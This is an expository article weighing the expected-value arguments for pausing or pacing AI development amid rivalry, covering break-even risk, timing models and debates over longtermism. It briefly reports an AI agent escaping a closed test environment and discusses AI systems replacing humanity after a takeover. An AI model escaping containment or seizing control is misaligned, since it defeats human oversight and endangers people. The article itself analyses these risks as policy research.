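# Whether to restrict a risky technology when rivals may build it anyway: the expected-value arguments

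## The decision and the terms needed to analyse it

Whether to restrict a risky technology when rivals may build it anyway is a problem in decision theory and technology governance. It arises when a developer believes that its technology could do great good or cause a catastrophe, and knows that others are building it too. If the developer holds back, the danger may be avoided, delayed, or created just as soon by someone less careful. Holding back also gives up or postpones some of the benefit. Governments face the same choice when they decide what developers on their territory may do.

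Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main present case, because its leading developers describe their own position in much this way. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The risks he lists include loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In his view, building nothing would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, while building too fast would be reckless. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, chief executive and president of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, take a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. They believe that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and they give this as the reason both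 to keep building AI and to limit how far it may exceed human ability.

The developers are also close in capability. The frontier is the most capable level of the technology that any developer has reached, and a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the frontier with an index that combines many tests of ability. Google DeepMind took the record on that index from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back sixteen days later. Leads between countries are longer. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months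 in early 2026.

Leads this short limit what a developer can do alone, because a developer that pauses for longer than its lead may be behind a rival when it resumes. Past delays are only a rough guide to how long a rival would need to catch up, though. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, while analysts saw other possible explanations for the narrowing gap. If the accusation is right, the followers' progress depends partly on the leader's models, and they would slow down somewhat if the leader stopped.

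### Forms of restriction

Restriction means any rule or decision that stops, delays or slows development, whoever imposes it. Permitting development means letting the developers set its speed. Several options lie between permission and a complete ban, and people who argue about "a pause" often have different ones in mind.

The mildest is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more mechanical version. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a set of common limits, based partly on how well each company's models predict text. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its systems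 had reached a particular milestone.

In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops advancing its capabilities whether or not others do. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". The company now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

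A conditional pause begins or continues only if rivals meet a stated condition, usually that they pause too. Offering one costs little, because the developer gives nothing up until the condition holds. The hard part is finding out whether it does hold. (Some writers use the same phrase for a pause that begins when tests find a dangerous capability. That is a different proposal, because one developer could adopt it without looking at its rivals at all.)

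The most restrictive option is a ban by agreement, in which everyone able to build the technology promises not to, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. Such a ban needs a way to detect cheating and a way to deal with countries that never signed.

These options differ enough that a person can reject one and argue for another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. An argument against a unilateral pause may not apply to pacing, and the case for pacing may not support a ban.

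### Expected value

To compare the options, most of the literature uses expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a technology can turn out in only two ways. If it goes well, the result is worth 100, in whatever unit measures how good things are for people. If it ends in catastrophe, the result is worth −1,000. Never having the technology is worth 0. With a 12% probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building is

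0.88 × 100 + 0.12 × (−1,000) = 88 − 120 = −32.

The expected value is negative even though success is more than seven times as likely as catastrophe, because the harm from a catastrophe is ten times as large as the benefit of success. With these values, the break-even risk, at which building and not building have the same expected value, is about 9%.

Both inputs are open to dispute. In these calculations, a catastrophe is an outcome that ends or permanently ruins what is being valued. The standard example is human extinction. Companies sometimes define catastrophe more broadly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing the most serious dangers of its models, "catastrophic risk" covers both existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The broader class of events should be more probable than extinction alone,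 so two people who quote different figures may be estimating the probability of different events.

The probability of catastrophe cannot be estimated from past cases, because no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe of this kind. It is a degree of belief, and informed people hold very different ones. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and, where necessary, hold back their models. The objection is sound, and an expected-value calculation can account for it by giving each option its own probability of catastrophe. Much of the argument over restriction is about how far those probabilities differ.

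### The baseline, absolute risk and marginal risk

An option's expected value means little without a baseline, which is what would happen if the decision-maker did not take that option. An expected value of −32 for building is a reason not to build if the alternative is a world without the technology. But if rivals will go ahead regardless, the baseline is a world in which they have built it, and that world may be worth less than −32.

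Absolute risk is the total probability of catastrophe from the technology, whoever builds it. Marginal risk is the difference that one developer's choice makes to that total, given what others would do. Suppose three companies are racing and the absolute risk is 12%. If the most careful company left, the other two would carry on without its safety research or its example, and the absolute risk would rise to 13%. The marginal risk of its staying is therefore minus one percentage point. The company can truthfully tell the public that it makes the world safer, even though it is taking part in a race with a 12% chance of catastrophe.

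Amodei defends the founding of Anthropic with this kind of comparison. He argues that a company that built carefully, and led others to do the same, could make the overall risk lower than if the company had never existed. Whether this is true depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, which adds to the marginal risk.

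Anthropic's written policy also defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems impose relatively less risk once one considers the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The word "unavoidably" matters because a single company may well be unable to prevent what its competitors do, while a government that can regulate all of them might be able to.

### Three decision-makers

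The answer to "should we restrict it?" therefore depends on who "we" are. A company controls its own projects. A government can restrict every developer in its jurisdiction and bargain with other governments. All parties acting together could restrict everyone. Suppose companies A and B work in one country, and company C, which is some months behind, works in another. The table uses the earlier values for success and catastrophe, and all its probabilities are invented.

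| What happens | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C race | 12% | −32 |
| A stops alone, and B and C go on | 13% | −43 |
| A and B stop, and C builds alone | 15% | −65 |
| A and B slow down but stay ahead of C | 10% | −10 |
| A, B and C all slow down | 5% | +45 |
| Nobody ever builds it | 0% | 0 |

Company A can race, for an expected value of −32, or stop, for −43, so it races. Its government could force both A and B to stop, but that would give the worst result in the table. Making them slow down by no more than their lead over C raises the expected value to −10, so the government does that. If all parties could decide together, they would slow down jointly, for +45. But if even careful joint development carried a risk of, say, 10%, they would do better to forgo the technology, because building it would have an expected value of −10, compared with 0 for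 never having it.

The three decision-makers in this example agree about every probability and value, and reach different answers only because they control different things. Small changes in the numbers can also change the answer. If A's departure lowered the absolute risk to 11% instead of raising it to 13%, stopping alone would be worth −21, and A ought to stop. The example leaves out the downsides of delay and treats a good outcome as equally good whoever brings it about.

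In practice, the decision-makers also want different things. OpenAI looks at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", which correspond fairly closely to the company, the government and everyone together. Through the commercial lens, competition drives progress and gives people choice. Through the national lens, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A calculation that counts a company's profits or a country's advantage over its enemies can favour building even when one that counts everyone's interests equally does not.

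That gives some reason for suspicion when a company calculates the expected value for the whole world. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's call for a slowdown by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. This commercial stake gives outsiders good reason to want the company's estimates checked by someone without one, though it does not show that the estimates are wrong.

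In Amodei's plan, the steps available depend on who is acting. Anthropic could commit on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would have to coordinate to set common limits on the pace of progress, and some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support. Extending the effort to authoritarian states would require diplomacy and a way to verify compliance. Involving more parties could reduce risk further, but it is also harder to achieve.

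Treating two of the three decision-makers as single actors is also a simplification. The United States and China each contain companies that compete with one another and officials who disagree, so a government may be unable to carry out the option that looks best for it in the analysis. No institution decides for all parties together. The joint choice is a standard for judging the parties' separate choices, and they can reach it only by agreement.

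Three questions remain, each building on the one before. How high a probability of catastrophe could the benefits justify if a single decision-maker controlled the technology and had no need to hurry? How does the answer change if rivals will proceed whatever that decision-maker does? And how does it change if the rival projects differ in how dangerous they are, what their owners want, or how well their owners judge the risk?

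## How much risk the benefits could justify

Suppose that one decision-maker controls the technology and nobody else can build it. The baseline is then a world without the technology. Let B be what success adds to the value of that world, L what a catastrophe takes away from it, and p the probability of catastrophe. Building has a positive expected value when

(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0,

which is the same as

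p < B / (B + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. In the earlier example it is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The unit does not matter, because the fraction depends only on the ratio of L to B. The table compares the technology in that example with one whose benefits are ten times as large.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even risk if success adds 100 | Break-even risk if success adds 1,000 |
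|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

When L is many times larger than B, doubling L roughly halves the break-even risk. Two people who agree that success would add 100 and that the risk is 5% can still disagree about building if one thinks a catastrophe would lose 1,000 and the other thinks 10,000.

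Estimates of L differ by far more than that. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. People who count only the deaths get a very different break-even risk from people who count both losses.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In the simpler of his two models, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up". He uses them to show how the answer changes.)

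To compare growth with deaths, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of dying implies about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of annual consumption, and a gain of 10%, so the society should start. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Once it is worth ten times their annual consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and the society should stop.

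How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and often describe it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In that case, the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the first year is 12% against a gain of 10%, so the society should never start, even if γ is only 1.

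The large difference between γ = 1 and γ = 2 arises because, for any γ above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a year of life at today's average consumption has a utility of 6, and a year with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Success can add at most 1, while a catastrophe loses 6, so the break-even formula gives 1/7, or about 14%. That is too high, because people would also get richer without AI. When Jones includes ordinary growth of 2% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to 7.1%.

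That figure comes from the second model, in which society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
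|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, while doubling life expectancy raises it to more than a quarter. The limit on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to extra years of life, because a year gained is worth about as much as a year that a catastrophe would destroy. In this model, the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. It also depends on the assumption that AI would double human lifespans. Jones gives plausible reasons for that assumption but doesn't estimate its probability.

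Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, since they would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption, and much of the economic literature uses higher values. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find, using a model of AI takeover, that a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the danger of extinction could not be eliminated. They find that this result can reverse only if utility has no upper limit.

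In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and no medical gains, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But the 91% figure is based on a comparison between having the AI now and never having it, so all the extra years that future generations would live count as a benefit of the AI. If society could get the same medicine fifty years later at a lower risk, nearly all of those generations would still benefit. Jones notes that waiting may be best for as long as the risk can be reduced.

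Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

### A one-year pause in science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) counts the two losses separately. He focuses on biology and deliberately leaves out the dangers of AI. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring on what he calls a "time of perils", in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He asks whether it would be better to pause all science for one year, which would delay the perils by a year but also make the world lose a year of discoveries.

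Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year, which adds about 0.125% to a person's lifetime utility. The resulting health gains add another 0.26%. In his preferred model, these benefits outweigh the harm unless the time of perils raises everyone's annual risk of death by more than about 0.12%. COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so a pause would be worthwhile only if engineered pandemics killed about that many people in an average year.

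The forecasts Clancy uses are much lower than that. They come from a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated long-run risks. He infers from their answers that the time of perils would add 0.0021% to the annual risk of death by the superforecasters' estimates and 0.0385% by the experts'. On either forecast, science should continue, as long as the worst it can cause is a large number of deaths.

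Clancy then adds a term for extinction, because each extra year in the time of perils adds a chance of losing everything that would have come afterwards. At risks this low, the term is almost exactly the annual probability of extinction multiplied by the value of the long-run future. Clancy measures that value in years of present world welfare, where one unit is the total well-being of everyone now alive over one year.

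In the version of the model that treats health more realistically, his figures imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of present welfare on the superforecasters' view of the perils and 0.02 on the experts'. The superforecasters' answers imply a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction in each year of peril, so a pause is worthwhile only if the long-run future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare (0.03 × 625,000). On the experts' figure of 1 in 4,375, the threshold is only 95 years.

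Whether the future is worth that much depends partly on how far one discounts it. If humanity carried on much as now, with incomes growing by 1% a year, its future would be worth 19,000 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 0.05% a year, and 95 years at a rate of 1.4%. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommended rates as low as 1.1% for effects in the distant future. An official who trusted the experts and followed that guidance would favour the pause, but someone who trusted the superforecasters would favour it only if they hardly discounted the future.

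Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and both groups were predicting the effects of technologies that do not exist yet, so neither forecast is strong evidence. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk still differed by a factor of about 140 after hearing each other's arguments, which suggests that more discussion alone would not settle the question.

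### Future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the long-run future is worth vastly more than 19,000 years of present welfare. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

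Bostrom concludes from this that reducing extinction risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of its value, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. Reducing the risk by one point is worth a delay of 10 million years. No proposed pause comes close to that, so someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept almost any delay that makes extinction even slightly less likely.

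The forum post *pausing ai is positive expected value* applies this reasoning to AI with specific numbers. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at everything, has a 50% chance of going well if developers build it by 2034 and a 70% chance if they wait until 2100. Success in 2034 is worth 10²⁶ dollars. Success in 2100 is worth 1% less, because of the deaths and suffering that earlier AI would have prevented. Failure loses 10¹⁸ dollars, which is so small by comparison that it drops out of the calculation:

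Build by 2034: 0.50 × 10²⁶ = 5.0 × 10²⁵

Wait until 2100: 0.70 × 0.99 × 10²⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵

With these values, waiting would be the better choice even if it raised the chance of success only from 50% to 51%. The weak point is the assumption that civilisation would survive until 2100 without the technology. One commenter objected that civilisation might permanently collapse first. But waiting still has the higher expected value unless the chance of such a collapse before 2100 is above about 28%.

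With the same numbers, the break-even risk is 99.999999% if the alternative to building is never building, because success adds 10²⁶ and failure loses 10¹⁸. A decision-maker who accepted these values and could not wait ought to build even if catastrophe were almost certain. Very large stakes therefore support a delay that makes the technology safer, but not a permanent ban, which like a catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of the future's value. Anyone who favours a permanent ban on expected-value grounds has to think that humanity can have a very good future without the technology.

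Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, our main obligations are to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and failing to create a happy life harms nobody. Most people alive today will have died by 2100, so a safe superintelligence built that year would come too late for them. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes that view and finds that even high risks are often worth accepting.

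### If AI systems outlived humanity

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) objects to applying Bostrom's argument to AI at all. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a planet without civilisation, but AI systems that did so would presumably still exist, and they might build a civilisation and settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but it would not destroy the long-run future, so L would be nearer to eight billion lives than to 10²³.

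With the stakes reduced to that size, the harm from delay is substantial by comparison. Barnett thinks a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, because AI could cure the diseases, including those of old age, that would kill these people. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The one-year delay would prevent 800 million expected deaths and lead to fewer than 100 million, while the ten-year delay would prevent 80 million and lead to nearly a billion. On his figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a little more than one percentage point.

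The estimate of a billion lives is probably too high, because it assumes that medical progress would quickly follow the AI's arrival. Charlie Guthmann replied that new drugs take at least seven years to be approved, and that even a superintelligent AI would need laboratories and time for experiments. If medical progress were slower, fewer people would die because of a delay, so a smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

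Barnett doubts that a delay would reduce the risk by even one percentage point. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed the faults that appeared, and that AI models have been improving in the same way. This argument is reasonable for technologies whose accidents were survivable, but it is less reassuring about a failure that could kill everyone the first time it happened.

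Several people challenged the replacement claim itself. Toby Tremlett pointed out that AI might help someone make a biological weapon before AI systems could look after themselves. If that weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop too. Dylan Richardson doubted that AI minds would resemble human ones closely enough to build a civilisation. They might have only brief, disconnected experiences, or mostly bad ones.

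David Denkenberger replied that Barnett's conclusion requires a future run by AI to be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. If the future could contain 10²³ lives, a difference of one part in a million is equivalent to 10¹⁷ lives, more than ten million times the present population. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it, in which case humans would gain only a somewhat longer period of control. Denkenberger responded that the stakes would still be astronomical with even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently.

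Denkenberger's argument makes the stakes large again, but it does not establish which future is better. If AI systems would live better lives than humans, a takeover would increase the total value of the future, however terrible it was for the people who died. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats how much AI well-being counts as a choice that society has to make, and represents it as a weight between 0 and 1 in its measure of welfare. At 0, AI is only a tool, and the resources that AI systems consume for their own ends are a loss. At 1, AI systems count as humanity's descendants, and their well-being can make up for the collapse of human consumption.

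This weight can affect the answer in the forum example, which assumes that a future run by AI would have no value. One commenter disputed that assumption, and the post's author agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. But waiting is still the better choice unless the AI-run future has at least 95% of the value that success would bring. Barnett's objection would reverse the example's conclusion only for someone who thinks the two futures are about equally good, or who gives future people little weight.

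### Guessed probabilities and vast stakes

Most of the probabilities in these examples are guesses, and AI developers' guesses differ widely. For a single choice between building and not building, an expected-value calculation uses the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should therefore act as if it were 10%. Uncertainty about the risk is not, by itself, a reason to build or to hold back.

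Averaging can let a high estimate largely determine the result, though, even when the person averaging thinks that estimate is probably wrong. Suppose an official reading Clancy's report gives the superforecasters 90% of the weight and the biosecurity experts 10%. The average risk of extinction is then 15 times the superforecasters' figure, and a pause is justified if the future is worth at least about 1,200 years of present welfare, instead of 19,000.

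Guesses about the size of the future can have an even stronger effect. Clancy gives the example of a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans will settle the galaxy, multiplying the population a billion times for billions of years. That chance alone is worth at least a million years of present welfare, enough to justify the pause even on the superforecasters' forecast. Nobody can tell whether the right probability is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion, yet the decision depends on it. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

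Very unlikely outcomes can also be a reason to build. There might be a one-in-a-trillion chance that a pause would become a permanent ban and keep humanity from ever leaving Earth. Once a calculation includes possibilities this remote, its result depends on which of two unmeasurable probabilities is larger.

Discounting the future is one way to limit the problem. If humanity faced a constant 0.1% chance of extinction every year, a population like today's could expect to last about 1,000 years, and the stakes would be manageable. But the stakes become enormous again if there is even a small chance that the annual risk will eventually fall close to zero. The ceiling in Jones's model does not solve the problem either, because it limits each person's well-being, not the number of people.

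Another response is to leave the far future out of public decisions. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that the argument from future generations would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policies on that argument. They also argue that governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

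Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supports that claim with figures. Judging by the value people place on their own lives, each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If that risk were spread over twenty years, spending 5% of output a year to remove it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending worked. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

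The break-even formula is also limited because it compares only building with not building. A 5% risk may be below the break-even level and still not be worth taking if a modest amount of money or time would reduce it to 2%. For a decision-maker without rivals, the case for delay depends on how quickly the risk falls during the delay.

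## How long to wait before building

A decision-maker without rivals can also build later. Each month of delay postpones the benefits, and some people die before they can enjoy them. But it also gives safety researchers another month to make the technology less dangerous and to find out how dangerous it is. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk from one more month is worth more than the benefits lost.

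Suppose a technology would let people live far longer but has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. One more month of research lowers the risk by about 0.18 percentage points. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 0.21% of them die during that month. An earlier launch would have given them an 80% chance of a much longer life, so the delay denies that longer life to about 0.17% of the population. The reduction in risk is slightly larger than this loss, so the decision-maker should wait. If the risk were only 5%, a month of research would lower it by 0.04 points but deny a longer life to 0.20% of the population, so it would be better to launch at once.

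### Bostrom's timing model

The example uses the assumptions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do. The patient may die during surgery, but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

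The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

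(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This uses the same break-even formula, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The result depends heavily on assuming a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

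(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The table gives the best delay for a range of starting risks.

| Starting risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
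| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When research is very fast, a short delay removes most of the risk, but when it is very slow, a delay achieves little while people go on dying. Long delays are best only if the starting risk is high and research makes slow but real progress.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best plan is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, Bostrom finds that the best delay becomes 29 years, because discounting reduces the value of the centuries they might gain far more than the value of the years they might soon lose. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best plan is again to launch at once. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is right or has measured how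 fast safety research reduces the risk.

Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. A realistic amount of this caution lengthens most delays only a little. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the launch would still happen when the risk had fallen to about 21%.

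### Moving fast, then pausing

We have assumed so far that a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks it would be most useful just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, developers are five years away from such a system, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, drops to 25% a year for the following year, and then falls further.

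On these assumptions, five years of work before the system exists removes 23% of the risk, while the first 1.3 years afterwards remove 48%. If the starting risk is 20% and the decision-maker can speed up development without limit, the best plan is to build the system immediately and wait 1.3 years before launching it. If they cannot speed up development, the best pause is about nine months. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

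The advice to hurry and then pause is risky for any developer that might be unable to pause. In this scenario, hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years cuts the risk from 20% to about 10%. Without the pause, the risk stays at 20%, which is worse than the 15% from taking the full five years and then launching immediately. A developer with close rivals would be under most pressure to launch just when it has to wait. Leads are now only a few months, so no developer could pause alone for 1.3 years and stay ahead.

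### Objections to the timing model

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch would kill. One commenter pointed out that the simplest model would then favour killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% got to live for 1,400 years. The average life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter added that anyone who cares about later generations should think the gamble even worse than the certain deaths of 97%, since the surviving 3% could have descendants.

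Bostrom replied that a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, but that he does not call such a risk acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the commenter's lottery would produce extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they depend on moral considerations that are not in the formula. The more complicated models also omit most of these considerations, so their results cannot settle what a government may do to its citizens either.

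Other critics objected that the model ignores future people. Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive now want things that a count of their own years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that carries on. Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the model's moral view as correct, but he thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

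Leaving out future people makes the best delay much shorter. Suppose the value of all later generations is nine times the value of the longer lives that people alive today could gain, and that nothing else would destroy civilisation during the wait. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, counting future people raises the best delay from 9 years to about 38 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 1%. Nine is a very low multiple by the standards of Bostrom's own earlier work on the long-run future.

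Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom tests an extreme version, in which the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as a capable system exists. In the scenario with five years to go and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause rises from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. A new treatment could affect the decision even before it was available, because if people were confident that it would arrive within five years, most of them could expect to survive a much longer wait. However, AI systems just short of superintelligence might make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

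The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst-off would usually favour launching sooner. His argument holds only if the benefits would reach them, which his model assumes.

The models also treat the launch date as the decision-maker's choice. Bostrom warns that trying to impose a pause could push the work towards secret projects, armed forces or less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous, a problem known as an overhang. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. He concludes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

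### Waiting for information

A delay can help even if it doesn't make the technology safer, because the decision-maker may learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous to build. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. This benefit is largest when a step is irreversible, since a developer can undo a reversible step after bad news.

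With the earlier values of 100 for success and −1,000 for catastrophe, and a 5% risk of catastrophe, building now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. If a year's delay reduced the value of success to 95 but revealed for certain whether the technology would cause a catastrophe, the decision-maker would build only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.95 × 95, or about 90. Waiting would therefore have about twice the expected value of building now, even though building now is better than never building. If the year revealed nothing, waiting would have an expected value of only about 40, and building now would be better.

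How much people learn from waiting a year depends on where the information comes from. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects of a technology become visible only with time, however widely people use it, while others appear only when developers build or deploy it on a larger scale. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing may reveal a danger only after developers have taken the step that causes it.

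In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it can never scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more eager than society to go ahead because it receives a large share of the gains or does not bear all the harm. The regulator could respond with taxes, a permanent cap or more complicated rules, but it does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

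Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible worst-case result. The limit caps the scale of the technology, and the cap can rise over time depending on what the regulator has learned. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the firm to go faster. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can give a better result than the path the regulator would have chosen.

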